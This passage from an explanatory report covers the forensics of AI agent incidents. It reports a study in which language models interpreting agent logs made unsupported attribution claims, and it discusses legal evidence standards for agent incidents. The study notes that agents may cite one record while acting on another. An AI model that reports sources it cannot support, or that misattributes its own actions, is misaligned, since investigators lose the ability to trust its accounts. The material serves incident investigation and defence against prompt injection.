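Even a complete and accurate log has to be interpreted, and another language model may do the interpreting, as happened when Hugging Face reconstructed its intrusion. Yun and colleagues tested two models as log analysts, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on logs from agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study's banking logs needed a table to translate source labels such as "in-3".

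For one action in each of 64 cases, the analyst had to say whether a value such as an account number was in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited as its source. The analyst could also reply that the evidence was insufficient. The researchers scored each answer twice, once against the full record and once against what the supplied evidence could support.

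Even without the table, Sonnet found the right earlier records in all 64 cases, but it had trouble with the citations. The results below are for the 28 cases that nobody could settle without the table.

| Analyst | Table supplied? | Supported answers | Correctly declined | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
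| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Luna's two remaining cases with the table were other kinds of error, such as declining to answer when the evidence was there.

Across all 64 cases, supplying the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that the evidence justified from 26 to 49, but the number that matched the full record rose only from 46 to 49, because Sonnet had often guessed correctly without the table.

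Giving the analyst more material can lead to more unsupported claims. With only the log of tool calls, which contained no citations, Luna declined to name a cited source in all 64 cases. After the researchers added the agent's own account of its sources, still without the table, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet made 28. Agreement between two models also doesn't show that the evidence supports their answer. In 11 cases without the table, both analysts gave the same correct answer, but the evidence did not support it.

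Yun and colleagues propose checking such findings with a simple program. For a given value, the program finds *H*, the set of earlier records that contain exactly that value. It takes *B*, the labels the agent cited, and uses the table *m* to translate them into records. The supported sources are the records in both sets:

*J* = *H* ∩ *m*(*B*)

For the payment that cited "in-3", the program names the bill if it has the table and declines to answer if it doesn't.

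The program was right in all 64 cases, but it applied the same rules that the researchers had used to define a right answer. The language models made 12 to 16 mistakes in 64 cases even with the table, which is a good reason to leave this step to a program and use the model to suggest where to look. Like Agent-Sentry's search for copied values, the program would miss a value that the agent had reworded. A citation also doesn't prove influence, since the agent may have cited one record and acted on another.

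The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank. The researchers removed the table themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack such a table. They also didn't compare the models with human investigators, who may guess too.

### What courts and regulators ask for

A court may want to know how often a method gives the wrong answer. In *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision on expert evidence, the error rate is one of several factors judges can consider. Sardianos and colleagues treat it as a design target. They also note that in the EU, national law decides what evidence a court will admit.

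By that standard, the methods for agents are immature. No study has measured how often the whole procedure, from collecting the logs to naming a cause, attributes an action to the wrong text or party. HANSARD has no error rates, and Yun and colleagues provide them for one narrow task.

An expert who presented the ledger case would also have to explain how the evidence reached the court. A hash can show that a transcript hasn't changed since someone collected it, but not that it came from the furniture maker's machine or who had access to it before it was collected. Yun and colleagues recommend keeping each finding with the exact records that support it, because a later set of records may justify a claim that an earlier set did not.

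According to Sardianos and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems within short deadlines, and the reports must describe any causal link that is established or reasonably likely. "Reasonably likely" is a lower standard than HANSARD's tier for causal claims, so a company might have to report a suspected injection before anyone has replayed the run.

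In a lawsuit, the burden of proof may fall on the party with the fewest records. A supplier suing over its stolen bank details, for example, would have neither the transcript nor the vendor's log. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have let courts presume causation in some cases unless the defendant rebutted it, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

People accused based on a proprietary system's output often can't inspect the system. HANSARD's published hashes would let them check that a log hasn't been altered, without the vendor having to reveal its model. But they would need to run the model themselves to challenge a replay.
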